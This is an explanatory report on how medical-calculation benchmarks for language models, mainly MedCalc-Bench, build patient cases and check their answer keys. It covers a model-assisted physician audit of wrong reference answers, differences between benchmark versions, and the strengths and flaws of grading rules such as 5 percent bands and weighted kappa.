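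The generator draws new values if the arithmetic fails, for example because of a division by zero, but it doesn't reject impossible patients. One printed case has a blood sodium of 1793.74 milliequivalents per liter, about 13 times the normal level. The model put it into the formula and returned a blood concentration of 3607.4, which is correct for those inputs, but a physician would have questioned the sodium result. In another case, the generator picked injuries separately and produced a patient with a completely severed aorta, burns over at least 90 percent of the body and a sprained neck.

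A case can also state its inputs as the score's own categories, so the model doesn't have to compare measurements with cut-offs. For example, Mao and colleagues print a CURB-65 case that gives the patient's age as "<65 years" and the urea nitrogen as ">19 mg/dL".

Clinicians can write more believable patients. For *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, a senior cardiologist wrote 30 outpatient-style notes of 100 to 200 words, and three cardiologists evaluated each one. Ten of the notes describe patients for whom SCORE2, the European calculator in the study, is ruled out by a condition such as diabetes or existing heart disease. Writing the notes lets researchers include such patients deliberately instead of relying on a collection of case reports to contain them by chance.

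### Building MedCalc-Bench

Khandekar and colleagues combined case reports with written patients. They began with a pool of about 180,000 public notes. Some 167,000 were patient summaries from published case reports, and nearly 13,000 came from medical exam questions. Another 215 came from research competitions on searching medical text, and people with medical training had invented most of these. The team then narrowed the pool and produced the answers in five steps:

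1. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, searched each note for 32 common inputs, such as creatinine or a history of stroke. A note with at least one input for a calculator went on that calculator's shortlist.
2. GPT-3.5 judged whether each shortlisted patient met MDCalc's conditions for using the calculator. Its instructions were to ignore missing values and to make its best inference if the note was unclear.
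3. GPT-4, a stronger model, extracted the remaining inputs. The team kept a note only if it gave every numerical input and at least half of all the inputs.
4. Medical professionals checked and corrected the extracted values.
5. A script for each calculator turned the values into an answer and a step-by-step explanation.

The sample outputs in the paper's appendix show why the fourth step was necessary. GPT-3.5 recorded the bilirubin of a 23-year-old man with hepatitis as "0.34 centimeters", which was the thickness of his gallbladder wall. The note gives his bilirubin as 7.93 milligrams per deciliter. GPT-3.5 also recorded his pulse of 110 as his systolic blood pressure, which the note doesn't give. This output was used only to shortlist notes, so neither mistake would have set a reference answer directly.

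The appendix also shows the eligibility and extraction steps for CURB-65 for a 70-year-old man with a fever and a productive cough. GPT-3.5 classified him as eligible but wrongly listed his age, breathing rate and urea nitrogen as missing. A physician might have hesitated because CURB-65 is for pneumonia acquired outside hospital, and he had recently been in hospital with pneumonia and then spent three weeks in a rehabilitation facility. GPT-4 extracted his values correctly and marked confusion as "Not Mentioned". His age, urea and blood pressure add one point each, so he scores 3. He was on dialysis, so his urea might well have been high without pneumonia, but CURB-65 adds the point regardless of the cause.

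After the checks, 34 of the 55 calculators had at least one usable note. The team capped each calculator at 20 notes, but some had far fewer, such as MELD-Na with five and an index of insulin resistance with two. The team created 20 notes for each of the other 21 calculators. According to the main text, the notes for ten of these calculators came from templates, and clinicians wrote the notes for the other eleven. The appendix reverses the two numbers and is probably right, because it names eleven templated calculators.

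About 420 of the 1,047 test items (40 percent) describe patients invented for the test. The share is higher for the 12 risk calculators, at least six of which have notes written by clinicians, according to the appendix.

The templated notes are short, averaging 25 words for due dates and similar calculations. Notes for laboratory equations, which mostly come from the public pool, average 891. One template picks three opioids and gives each a random dose and frequency. Khandekar and colleagues describe the values as clinically plausible, but one of their three printed examples has a patient taking 30 milligrams of fentanyl inside the cheek. Doctors prescribe that drug in micrograms, and 30 milligrams would very likely be fatal. The code also appears to store fentanyl doses in micrograms. If so, the answer key and the note differ by a factor of a thousand.

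Clinicians writing notes received a spreadsheet of preset values for each patient and were instructed to add irrelevant findings, vary the units and avoid naming conditions outright. For a patient with mild liver disease, the suggested wording describes fatigue, abdominal discomfort and raised liver enzymes that call for hepatitis tests. Such wording makes the note harder to interpret, but it also makes the answer less certain, because a careful reader could decide that nobody has diagnosed liver disease yet.

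The sample note for the Wells criteria for pulmonary embolism contradicts its own spreadsheet. The preset values include no signs of a clot in the leg, but the note describes a swollen, warm and tender calf. Those signs are worth three points, so the spreadsheet gives a score of 7 while the note supports 10. Both scores are high risk on the usual three-level scale, but a test that requires an exact match would mark 10 as wrong.

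Case reports pose a different problem because they are written after the diagnosis is known. In one test item, the model must apply the PERC rule, which helps doctors decide whether they can rule out a lung clot without further tests, but the note already reports a scan that found clots in both lungs. A model can still count the criteria, but no doctor would need the answer. A benchmark builder could end such a note just before the result that establishes the diagnosis.

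Ye and colleagues later estimated that at least 27 percent of the test's reference answers were wrong or impossible to compute, so the professionals' checks missed many errors. The dataset has also changed since publication. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, describes it as 1,100 questions, with exactly 20 for each calculator. Results from the two versions aren't directly comparable, and *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) argues for evaluating models within one fixed version.

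Questions in MedCalc-Bench normally name the quantity to calculate. *MeNTi* (2024) introduced CalcQA, a test based on real cases in which the model must choose among 44 calculators. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) has 2,268 cases, some of which require several calculators or the use of one calculator's output as input to another. Some of its questions state only a clinical goal. Choosing the calculator is closer to a doctor's work, but it means the answer key also depends on somebody's judgment about which calculator suits the patient.

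### Hospital records

*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* argues that written vignettes and concise case reports lack the complexity and noise of real documents, such as discharge letters that run to several pages. One letter may list a patient's hypertension and the next may omit it. Laboratory values from the hospital's database are usually reliable, but a history of stroke may appear only in free text, so clinicians have to read the patient's file to produce the reference answer.

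*MedMCP-Calc* (2026) also requires the model to find the inputs in a patient's electronic record instead of receiving them in a note. Its builders checked each input and answer against the patient's information, using three calculator websites as the standard. This checking takes much longer than running a script on preset values, and the answers still depend on what the record contains.

### Repeated, missing and implied findings

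Patients' measurements change, so a long note can support several answers. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 milligrams per deciliter at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The Cockcroft-Gault equation, which estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, gives about 61 milliliters per minute with the first value and 30 with the second.

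MedCalc-Bench's convention for such cases isn't entirely clear. Khandekar and colleagues prompted for the value at the time the note was written, excluding past history and results after treatment. Elsewhere they say they took values from the first day of admission, and they admit this day can be hard to identify. Krohn-Grimberghe uses the first emergency or inpatient visit in the note and fills any gap with the closest earlier value, so this man's height and weight come from the outpatient visit.

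Two readers who follow that rule should both get 30. That may still be a poor estimate of the man's kidney function, because the equation assumes a stable creatinine and his had just doubled.

Values from different visits can also end up in the same calculation. In the sample output for the man with hepatitis, GPT-3.5 took a liver enzyme from his second visit and his platelet count from his third. FIB-4, one of the 55 calculators, estimates liver scarring from these two values, age and a second enzyme. His score is 3.0 if both enzymes are from the second visit and the platelet count is from the third, and 5.9 if all three are from the third.

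MedCalc-Bench excludes notes that lack a required number, but its scripts count an unmentioned condition as absent. When every criterion in a score adds points, this can only lower the total. For example, the 70-year-old with pneumonia scores 3 because his note doesn't mention confusion, but if he was confused, his score should be 4. The assumption is fairly safe here, since a doctor would probably have recorded confusion in a man with a serious infection. It is less safe for a family history of blood clots, which adds points to the Caprini score but which few notes would mention either way.

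A test builder can avoid the guess by adding a line to the note saying the patient has none of the unlisted findings. This works for invented patients, but the builder can't add the line to a real note without knowing it is true. *AgentMD*, a system that ran calculators on 9,822 admission notes from an intensive-care database, can instead report a best-case and a worst-case score when values are missing. For the man with pneumonia, the range would be 3 to 4. If many criteria are missing, the range may be too wide to be useful, and abstention is the better reference answer.

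A benchmark also needs a rule for conditions that a note implies but doesn't name. The extraction prompts had GPT-4 infer these conditions but never infer a number. They didn't specify whether a drug or a single high reading was enough evidence of a condition. A benchmark builder could set the rule for each criterion, for example by counting hypertension if the note gives the diagnosis or mentions that the patient takes a drug for it, and ignoring single readings.

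The model being tested must also receive such rules. MedCalc-Bench's question about creatinine clearance explains in detail which body weight to use, but not which day's creatinine. The prompt for the model that extracted the values included the rule about dates, but the standard test prompt contains only the note and the question. A model that used another day's value would lose the point without making an arithmetic or medical mistake.

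### Fresh patients and memorized answers

MedCalc-Bench is public, and most of its longer notes were on the internet before the test existed, so a model may have seen a test item and its answer during training. One item describes an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.4, and its answer is a creatinine clearance of 25.238. A model that has memorized this number can give it without doing the calculation.

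A generator makes such recall useless by changing the patient's values. If the man's creatinine is 1.7 instead, the answer becomes 20.8, and a model that repeats 25.238 is wrong. The builder can also generate new patients after a model's release, so the answers for those patients can't have been in its training data.

A model that has practiced on the same kind of question can still have an advantage when the numbers are new. Mao and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B on cases from their own generator. Its accuracy on separate cases from that generator rose from 25.4 to 40.8 percent. On MedCalc-Bench, its accuracy went from 21.5 to 20.0 percent, a difference of about 16 questions that could easily be due to chance. The training cases were in Chinese and MedCalc-Bench is in English, which may partly explain why the gain didn't carry over. A smaller model, trained on a mixture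 of medical and mathematical problems, improved by about two points on both tests. Still, anyone who saw only the larger model's result on the generator's cases would have greatly overestimated its improvement at medical calculation.

A mistake in the program, such as the wrong constant for men in CKD-EPI, will produce wrong reference answers for new patients, and a model trained on them will learn the error. Generating new patients also does little to prevent memorization when a calculator has few possible inputs, since a model could learn all 384 answers for the revised Geneva score.

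A benchmark builder who wants both realistic notes and new answers can change the values in a real note and recalculate the answer. The rest of the note must then be consistent with the new values. If the builder raises the creatinine from 1.0 to 4.0, for example, the note can no longer describe kidney function as normal.

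## Checking the reference answers

Even with a correct program and a believable patient, a reference answer can be wrong if the program receives the wrong values. In MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 extracted most of the values from the notes and medical professionals corrected them, so Khandekar and colleagues describe the test as more than 1,000 manually reviewed cases. Ye and colleagues at Stanford rechecked those cases between July and October 2025, published their audit that December, and revised it in 2026.

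### An audit in three phases

Physicians' time was the scarce resource, so the team used a language model to decide which cases physicians should see.

In the first phase, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the existing answers. For each of the 1,047 test cases, it received the note, the question, the reference answer, the values GPT-4 had extracted and a description of the scoring rule. The team instructed it to look up the rule on the web, compare the extracted values with the note, redo the calculation and flag only errors that mattered clinically. Because the model's output can vary between runs, the team ran it five times on each case and counted an answer as a likely error only if at least four runs rejected it.

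The model flagged 279 answers, or 26.6 percent, across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team then reviewed seven flagged cases from his own specialty and agreed with the model's criticism in all seven. This agreement was enough to justify checking further, but he had chosen the cases himself and read the criticism before judging them.

In the second phase, Gemini received only the note and the question, because seeing the existing answer might have swayed it. Working as an agent (a model that uses tools), it had to find its own answer with web search and Python. Ye and colleagues illustrate the task with the LACE score, which estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to hospital unexpectedly soon after discharge. In their example, a 72-year-old man with heart failure is admitted through the emergency department and stays four days. His comorbidity index is 2, and he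 visited the emergency department twice in the previous five months. The agent has to find these four facts and convert them into points: 4 for the length of stay, 3 for the emergency admission, 2 for the comorbidity index and 2 for the earlier visits, for a total of 11. If it also counted the current visit, it would get 12.

Five copies of the agent answered each question. The team accepted an answer if four copies agreed, or if three agreed and another came within 5 percent (or one day, for dates). A copy could answer "unknown" if the note lacked something essential. Comparing the accepted answers with the originals gives four groups.

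| Result of the recomputation | Cases | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| New answer within 5 percent of the original | 601 | 57.4% |
| New answer more than 5 percent away | 220 | 21.0% |
| Agents agreed that no answer can be computed | 66 | 6.3% |
| Agents did not agree with one another | 160 | 15.3% |

The two middle rows total 286 cases, or 27.3 percent of the test. Ye and colleagues conclude that at least this share is likely mislabeled, since the 160 undecided cases are probably harder than average and may contain many more errors.

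In the third phase, three physicians on the team, working blind, calculated the answers to 50 of the 286 disputed cases, with one physician per case. Their answers matched the new answers in 37 cases (74 percent) and the original answers in 10 (20 percent). The team adopted the physicians' answers for those 50 cases. Where these answers showed that the agents had consistently made a mistake on a calculator, the team also corrected that calculator's other cases.

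### Misread values, faulty rules and questions without an answer

One of the flagged cases is a 58-year-old man with diabetes whose blood had become dangerously acidic. The question asks for his anion gap corrected for albumin. The anion gap is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, and it rises when certain acids build up in the blood. His is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is very high. The correction adds 2.5 for every gram per deciliter that albumin is below 4 and subtracts 2.5 for every gram above it.

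The note doesn't give his albumin, and GPT-4 recorded his hemoglobin, 17.1 grams per deciliter, as albumin instead. That is roughly four times the normal albumin level. The program then returned 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. The arithmetic is right, but the correct response is that the note doesn't have enough information to compute the corrected gap.

The audit also found bugs in the scoring code, like those Krohn-Grimberghe later catalogued. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how conscious a patient is by adding ratings for eye opening, speech and movement, but the program counted one of the ratings twice. A patient rated 2 for eye opening, 3 for speech and 5 for movement should score 10. Counting speech twice gives 13, which changes the usual classification of a head injury from moderate to mild.

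Sometimes a question gives every value the calculator needs, but the calculator doesn't apply to the patient. One question asks for a 55-year-old woman's sodium, corrected for high blood sugar. High blood sugar draws water into the bloodstream and dilutes the sodium, so doctors adjust the measured level upward. But this woman had a liver tumor and dangerously low blood sugar, 33 milligrams per deciliter. The program applied the formula anyway and got 141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.392.

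This reference answer is wrong in principle but barely affects the grading of a numerical reply. A model that left her sodium at 141 would pass, since that is within 5 percent, but one that correctly replied that the correction doesn't apply would fail. Ye and colleagues would keep cases like these two and change the reference answer to "unknown", provided models are told they may abstain and get credit for doing so. That seems better than deleting the cases, because a model used in a hospital will be given notes with missing values and requests for the wrong calculator.

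Other cases have more than one possible answer. The physicians commented that in eight of them, the note covers several visits or stages of an illness and the question doesn't specify which one to score. They also pointed to changes in the rules. Older American guidance used a factor of 12 to convert a methadone dose above 60 milligrams a day to the equivalent dose of morphine, while the current factor is 4.7. A patient on 80 milligrams a day therefore takes the equivalent of either 960 or 376 milligrams of morphine, depending on the guidance used. Maryland and Utah still had the older factors in their published guidance in 2025. The builder has to rewrite such questions to specify the date or the rule, because a second physician can't settle them by reading the note more carefully.

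### How reliable the estimates are

The team chose the 50 cases because the two sets of answers disagreed on them, so the original answers were likely to do badly there. The physicians' results therefore don't show that only 20 percent of all MedCalc-Bench's answers are right.

The same results suggest that the share of wrong answers could be lower than 27.3 percent. If the original answer is right in 20 percent of all 286 disputed cases, then about 229 are wrong, or 22 percent of the test. The share stays at 22 percent if the original answers in the 160 undecided cases are all right, and rises to 37 percent if they are all wrong. This range assumes that the physicians' 50 cases are typical of the 286. Ye and colleagues make that assumption in an appendix, but elsewhere they describe the 50 as cases with high disagreement. If so, the original answers may be right more often in the rest.

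The team also defined agreement fairly generously. For whole-number scores below 20, they counted an answer one point away from the physician's as a match, although MedCalc-Bench requires point scores to be exact. Some of the 37 matches for the new answers, and some of the 10 for the old, may be a point off. The match rates are also imprecise because there were only 50 cases, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 60 to 84 percent for the new answers and 11 to 33 percent for the old. The new answers are clearly better on disputed cases, but about a quarter of them still didn't match the physicians'.

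Some of those mismatches could be the physicians' mistakes, but with only one physician per case, there is no way to tell. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which corrected a test of word meanings, shows how much reviewers can disagree. Three reviewers judged each of 363 disputed labels, and all three chose the same answer for only 124. Choosing a word's meaning is a different task from scoring a patient, but both involve judgment about ambiguous text, and that judgment varies most in disputed cases.

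No physician checked any of the 601 cases on which the original and new answers agree. If GPT-4 and Gemini misread a note in the same way, for instance by treating a drug as proof of a diagnosis, their answers match and no physician sees the case. Running five copies of Gemini doesn't help, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because all five are prone to the same errors. The similar totals from the first two phases aren't very reassuring either, because both phases used Gemini and could have reached those totals by flagging different cases.

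The appendix also contains a mistake. It estimates how far each set of answers is from the truth across the whole test, using the symmetric percentage error, which divides the gap between two numbers by their average. On the physicians' cases, this error averaged 72.7 percent for the original answers and 20.1 percent for the new ones. For the other 761 cases, the appendix assumes that the original answers are perfect and that the new ones are "by construction" within 5 percent of them, which caps their error at 5.13 percent. The estimates are then:

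- original answers: (286 × 72.7 + 761 × 0) / 1,047 = 19.9 percent
- new answers: (286 × 20.1 + 761 × 5.13) / 1,047 = 9.2 percent

But the 761 cases are the 601 agreements plus the 160 undecided cases, and the undecided cases have no accepted new answer to check against the 5 percent margin. Leaving them out gives 23.4 percent for the original answers and 10.0 percent for the new ones. The new answers still do better on the remaining 887 cases, so the mistake doesn't overturn the conclusion, but it does mean the estimate doesn't cover the whole test.

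### Effects on scores and training

In February 2026, the team ran four leading models on the 887 cases, with web search and code. The models scored between 62.5 and 69.4 percent against the original answers, 16 to 23 percentage points lower than against the recomputed ones. A model that reproduced every recomputed answer would score only about 68 percent against the originals, since 601 of the 887 match. The four models were already close to that score, so small differences between them on the original answers would be weak evidence of which was better.

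The higher scores may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. Gemini produced most of the new answers with the same kinds of tools, so other models may match its mistakes. The 887 cases also exclude those on which Gemini's answers were inconsistent.

Developers also train models on such answers. To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the same 4,593 cases from MedCalc-Bench's training set. They used reinforcement learning. Each copy attempted every question eight times, and training made the better-rewarded attempts more likely. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones, and kept everything else the same.

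| Cases used for testing | Trained on original answers | Trained on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases with new answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench 1.2 | 62.9–63.0% | 63.1–64.1% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | 61.6–62.3% | 63.0–64.2% |

Both copies started at 28 percent on the physicians' cases, so training on the original answers also helped, but much less. The 13.5-point gap is about seven cases out of 50. The second row covers more cases but is a less independent test, because the same procedure produced the test answers and one copy's training answers.

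The last two rows use later releases of the benchmark and give a range for two settings of the model. On these releases, the advantage shrinks to between 0.2 and 1.9 points. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a small model's limited ability to carry its training over to other tasks. That may be part of the reason, but the later releases test the same kind of task. Another possible explanation is that the model partly learned the conventions of the new answer key, or learned when to abstain. The original answers are always a number or a date, so the copy trained on them was never rewarded for answering "unknown", while 5.7 percent of the accepted new training answers were "unknown". The experiment shows that the choice of answer key changes what a model learns, but it is weaker evidence that the new key makes a model much better at medical calculation in general.

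### Removing cases and releasing new versions

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, removed faulty cases instead of recalculating their answers. They reviewed the original test by hand, had clinicians check the questionable cases and deleted 108, leaving 940. The last column of the table suggests how a test builder might have kept the deleted cases.

| Cases removed | Fault | Possible repair |
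|---|---|---|
| All due dates | Mistyped equation | Correct the code and rerun it |
| All QT intervals corrected by Bazett's formula | Question asks for seconds, answers are in milliseconds | Change the unit in the question |
| All APACHE II scores | 4 points for an oxygen gradient above 349, instead of 3 points for 350–499 and 4 from 500 | Correct the code and rerun it |
| All Caprini scores | A point for every woman, instead of only for pregnancy and certain obstetric conditions | Correct the code and reread the notes |
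| One FeverPAIN score | Wrong answer | Recalculate it |
| About 45 cases with negative answers | Upper and lower limits reversed | Swap the limits |

The reversed limits made those cases impossible to pass. For an answer of −2.75, a 5 percent band runs from −2.89 to −2.61. With the limits swapped, a reply has to be both above −2.61 and below −2.89.

Deleting cases is quick and avoids introducing new errors, but it removed four calculators entirely. Two of these were APACHE II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, and Caprini, which estimates the risk of blood clots after surgery, so the cleaned test is less useful for studying risk prediction. Most of the faults found this way affected a whole calculator or class of answers. Misread values are harder to find because they differ from one note to the next. When Wang and colleagues later gave annotators 50 model answers to assess,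 two had wrong reference answers. They replaced those two, found more problems and ended up with 46 model answers.

The MedCalc-Bench team has also revised the benchmark, replacing the 2024 release with versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025. The release notes mention fixes to calculators and replacements for mismatched notes, but according to Ye and colleagues they don't explain how the new answers were chosen or checked. Ye's team estimates that version 1.2 replaced about 70 percent of the original test cases and annotations. MedCalc-Bench Verified replaced version 1.2 in December 2025, again without a clear account of how it was verified. It was still being edited in January 2026.

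A model's score depends heavily on the benchmark version. Ye and colleagues tested two Anthropic models on the original release and version 1.2, using the same prompt and tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 50.7 to 65.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 62.6 to 80.5 percent. Anthropic had published 47.9 and 54.4 percent for these models without naming the version. Someone who compared Anthropic's figure for Sonnet with the version 1.2 result would see a gain of 26 points for the same model. Because version 1.2 changed the cases as well as the answers, the increase between versions doesn't measure how many of the old answers were wrong.

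Verified still contained errors. Krohn-Grimberghe gave one model the scoring rules for all 1,100 cases and ran a stronger model, GPT-5.2, on the 198 that the first model failed. GPT-5.2 failed 58 of these. He attributed 29 of the 58 failures to the model and 19 to the answer key or the grading, and couldn't decide about the other 10. Ten of the 19 came from missing chronic-health points in APACHE II. Wang's team had found a different fault in the same calculator. Another four came from a conflict between the units in the note and those in the answer.

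Nineteen cases are 1.7 percent of the test, but its overall error rate is unknown because he didn't examine cases that either model had passed. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test on long documents, has the same limitation and states it. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently and got wrong. This is an efficient way to find errors, but estimating the overall error rate would require a random sample.

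### A checking procedure for a new test

A builder can combine the useful parts of these audits:

1. Store the evidence with every answer: the extracted values, the passage in the note that supports each one, and the version of the rule. A checker can then see whether an error came from the reading or the calculation.

2. Run the checks that need no medical judgment. Inputs should be physically possible, which would have caught an albumin of 17.1. Scores should lie within the calculator's range, lower limits should be below upper limits, and the question and answer should use the same unit. A calculator's conditions of use can often be coded too, such as requiring high blood sugar before correcting sodium for it.

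3. Have models from at least two developers recompute every answer without seeing the original. Sort the cases into agreements, disagreements, cases with no computable answer and cases the models can't settle.

4. Give physicians a random sample from every group, including the agreements, and weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose physicians found errors in 3 percent of Ye's 601 agreements, 80 percent of the 286 disputed cases and half of the 160 undecided ones (the first and last rates are invented). The error rate for the whole test would be (0.03 × 601 + 0.80 × 286 + 0.50 × 160) / 1,047, or about 31 percent. A simple random sample is easier to analyze but less precise: 20 errors in 200 cases would put the true rate at roughly 7 to 15 percent.

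5. Assign at least two physicians to each sampled case, hide where the candidate answers came from, and fix the rule for settling disagreements beforehand. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* kept a label if two of three reviewers chose it, and removed 56 of its 363 disputed items because the reviewers all disagreed or at least two judged the item unanswerable. A calculator test can keep the unanswerable cases and label them "unknown", but it should rewrite or drop those with several defensible answers.

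6. Trace each confirmed error to its cause and look for the same cause elsewhere. A misread value may affect one case, while a wrong cut-off can affect every case for that calculator.

7. Publish corrections as a new numbered version, and leave the old one unchanged. The word-meaning project also publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the data, and keeps each reviewer's choice for every changed label. With a record like that, researchers can run the same model on both versions and work out which corrections changed its score.

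## Setting the rules for grading

Even with a sound answer key, the same replies can get very different scores depending on how close they must be to the reference answers. Five grading rules are common.

| Rule | An answer passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | it equals the reference answer | Khandekar and colleagues, for point scores and dates |
| 5 percent band | it is within 5 percent of the reference answer | Khandekar and colleagues, for all other equation calculators |
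| One point either way | a whole-number score is at most one point off | Ye and colleagues, for comparing labels with physicians' answers when the score is below 20 |
| Same risk category | it leads to the same category, such as high risk | Studies that compare models with clinicians |
| Mean error | no pass mark; the grader averages the errors | Ye and colleagues, on the physicians' cases |

Exact match suits point scores because adding up points involves no rounding, but it gives no credit for near misses. An answer that puts a due date one day too late gets zero, the same as an answer that puts it a year too late.

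Allowing one point either way makes sense when two physicians could disagree about a borderline finding, but it is too generous on short scales. CURB-65 runs from 0 to 5, so a model that answered 2 for every patient would pass whenever the right score was 1, 2 or 3. Under the PERC rule, a doctor can skip further tests for a lung clot only if the patient meets none of the criteria, so mistaking a 0 for a 1, or a 1 for a 0, changes the decision.

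### A creatinine clearance near a dosing cut-off

Take the 87-year-old man from MedCalc-Bench who weighs 48 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.4 milligrams per deciliter. The Cockcroft-Gault equation for men gives

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = (53 × 48) / (72 × 1.4) = 25.24 mL/min

With a 5 percent tolerance band, any answer from 23.98 to 26.50 passes.

Doctors often use this number to choose a dose. Suppose the man needed valganciclovir, an antiviral drug for an eye infection that can occur in people with AIDS. The drug's 2021 label, on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, gives the same equation below a dosing table. The starting dose is 450 milligrams once a day for a clearance of 25 to 39, but every two days for a clearance of 10 to 24. A model that misread his weight as 46 kilograms would answer 24.19. That answer would pass, but dosing by it would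 give him half the recommended amount.

The antibiotic meropenem has a dosing cut-off inside the same band. Pfizer's *MERREM IV* label recommends the full dose every 12 hours for a creatinine clearance of 26 to 50 mL/min and half that dose every 12 hours for 10 to 25 mL/min.

| Model's answer (mL/min) | 5 percent rule | Valganciclovir, starting dose | Meropenem, every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
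| 24 | pass | 450 mg every 2 days | half dose |
| 25 | pass | 450 mg every day | half dose |
| 26 | pass | 450 mg every day | full dose |
| 35 | fail | 450 mg every day | full dose |

The last row shows the reverse problem. An answer of 35 is 39 percent too high and fails, but the valganciclovir dose is the same as for the reference answer. For meropenem, the same error would double the dose. (The exact reference answer, 25.24, falls in the gap between Pfizer's two ranges, so a doctor has to round it first.)

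Narrowing the band would help, but a cut-off can fall inside a band of any width. It is better to grade the number and the resulting decision separately, and to include some patients close to each cut-off.

The band can still be much narrower than 5 percent if the question names the formula and the note gives every value, because correct calculations then differ only by rounding. Rounding 25.24 to 25 is an error of about 1 percent. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which an answer given to one decimal place must be within 0.05 of the reference answer, and an answer given to two must be within 0.005. If the reference answer is 25.238, a reply of 25.2 passes this rule and a reply of 25.25 fails, although 25.25 is closer. A benchmark builder can avoid this by asking for a fixed number of decimal places and using one band for every reply.

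### When relative error and mean error mislead

A percentage band is a limit on the relative error:

relative error = |answer − reference| / |reference|

A tolerance of 5% in either direction works well for quantities such as creatinine clearance, where an error of a given percentage matters about equally at any level. It works badly for blood sodium, which stays within a narrow range. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a 57-year-old man's sodium, corrected for high blood sugar, is 137.2 milliequivalents per liter. Any answer from 130.4 to 144.1 passes, from clearly low sodium almost to the top of the normal range.

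The band is also uneven on whole-number scales. MedCalc-Bench grades MELD-Na, the liver score, as an equation. If the reference answer is 14, only 14 passes, but if it is 22, then 21, 22 and 23 all pass.

For probabilities, the relative error band is too strict when the risk is low. If the Framingham score gives a ten-year risk of 2 percent, an answer of 2.2 percent fails, though few doctors would treat a patient differently at those two risks. A limit in percentage points, along with a check on the risk category, makes more sense. Relative error is also undefined when the reference answer is zero, as it often is for point scores.

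Mean error shows how far off the answers are, which a pass rate can't. If the grader ignores the signs of the errors, the mean shows their typical size but not their direction. If the grader keeps the signs, an answer 10 too high and one 10 too low average to zero, so the mean shows only whether the answers tend to be too high or too low.

A few extreme answers can also dominate an average of relative errors. Creatinine in micromoles per liter is about 88 times the figure in milligrams per deciliter. A model that reads a value in micromoles per liter as milligrams per deciliter gets a creatinine clearance 88 times too low, an error of 99 percent. The opposite mistake gives a clearance 88 times too high, an error of about 8,700 percent. One such answer in a set of 100 would raise the mean error to 87 percent even if the other 99 were perfect. Reporting the median error and a separate count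 of very large errors is safer.

Ye and colleagues' symmetric percentage error limits this effect because it can't exceed 200 percent. But on a point score, answering 1 instead of 0 is a 200 percent error, while answering 11 instead of 10 is an error of less than 10 percent.

### Weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement on risk category is the share of patients whom the model and the calculator put in the same category. That share can be high by chance. If the calculator rates 95 of 100 patients as low risk, a model that calls everyone low risk agrees with it 95 percent of the time.

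Weighted kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1968, corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of patients whom the calculator puts in category i and the model puts in category j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, which is the share of patients the calculator puts in category i multiplied by the share the model puts in category j. The weight wᵢⱼ is zero when the categories match and grows with the distance between them. With three categories, linear weights are ½ for neighboring categories and 1 for low against high. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the model that calls everyone low risk.

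In this invented example, two models each put 10 of 100 patients in the wrong category.

| Calculator's category | Patients | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 50 low | 50 low |
| Intermediate | 30 | 30 intermediate | 20 intermediate, 10 high |
| High | 20 | 10 intermediate, 10 high | 20 high |
| Weighted kappa | | 0.87 | 0.89 |

For model A, the observed disagreement is 0.10 × ½ = 0.05 and the expected disagreement is 0.38, so kappa is 1 − 0.05/0.38 = 0.87. The two kappas are almost equal, even though model A missed half of the high-risk patients and model B missed none, because kappa doesn't distinguish underestimates from overestimates.

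Kappa also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose a model puts 90 percent of low-risk patients and 90 percent of high-risk patients in the right category. If half the patients are high risk, kappa is 0.80. If only 5 percent are, kappa drops to 0.43. Comparing kappas from different groups of patients can be misleading. The weights matter too. Squared weights, which are also common, would raise model A's kappa from 0.87 to 0.91. A study should state its weights and print the full table of categories so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

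### Weighting underestimates against overestimates

A benchmark builder who thinks underestimates are worse than overestimates can penalize them more. If each category too low adds three penalty points and each category too high adds one, model A gets 30 and model B gets 10.

How much weight each error should get depends on how the calculator's result will be used. If a model underestimates a stroke score, a patient may miss out on an anticoagulant. If it overestimates creatinine clearance, a patient may get too much of a drug. For valganciclovir, too high a dose could damage the bone marrow, and too low a dose could let an infection destroy the patient's sight. Clinicians should therefore set the weights for each calculator and decision before anyone has seen the models' results. The report should also include the unweighted error counts, since readers may value the harms differently.

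Penalizing underestimates more heavily can also count the same harm twice. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug at a risk of 10 percent or more because the expected benefit and harm are equal at 10 percent. The cut-off is that low because missing a preventable event is much worse than prescribing a drug unnecessarily. Withholding the drug from a patient at 12 percent and giving it to a patient at 8 percent are then about equally bad mistakes. An extra penalty for underestimates would be justified only if the cut-off didn't already reflect how much worse a missed event is.

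### Right answers from wrong working

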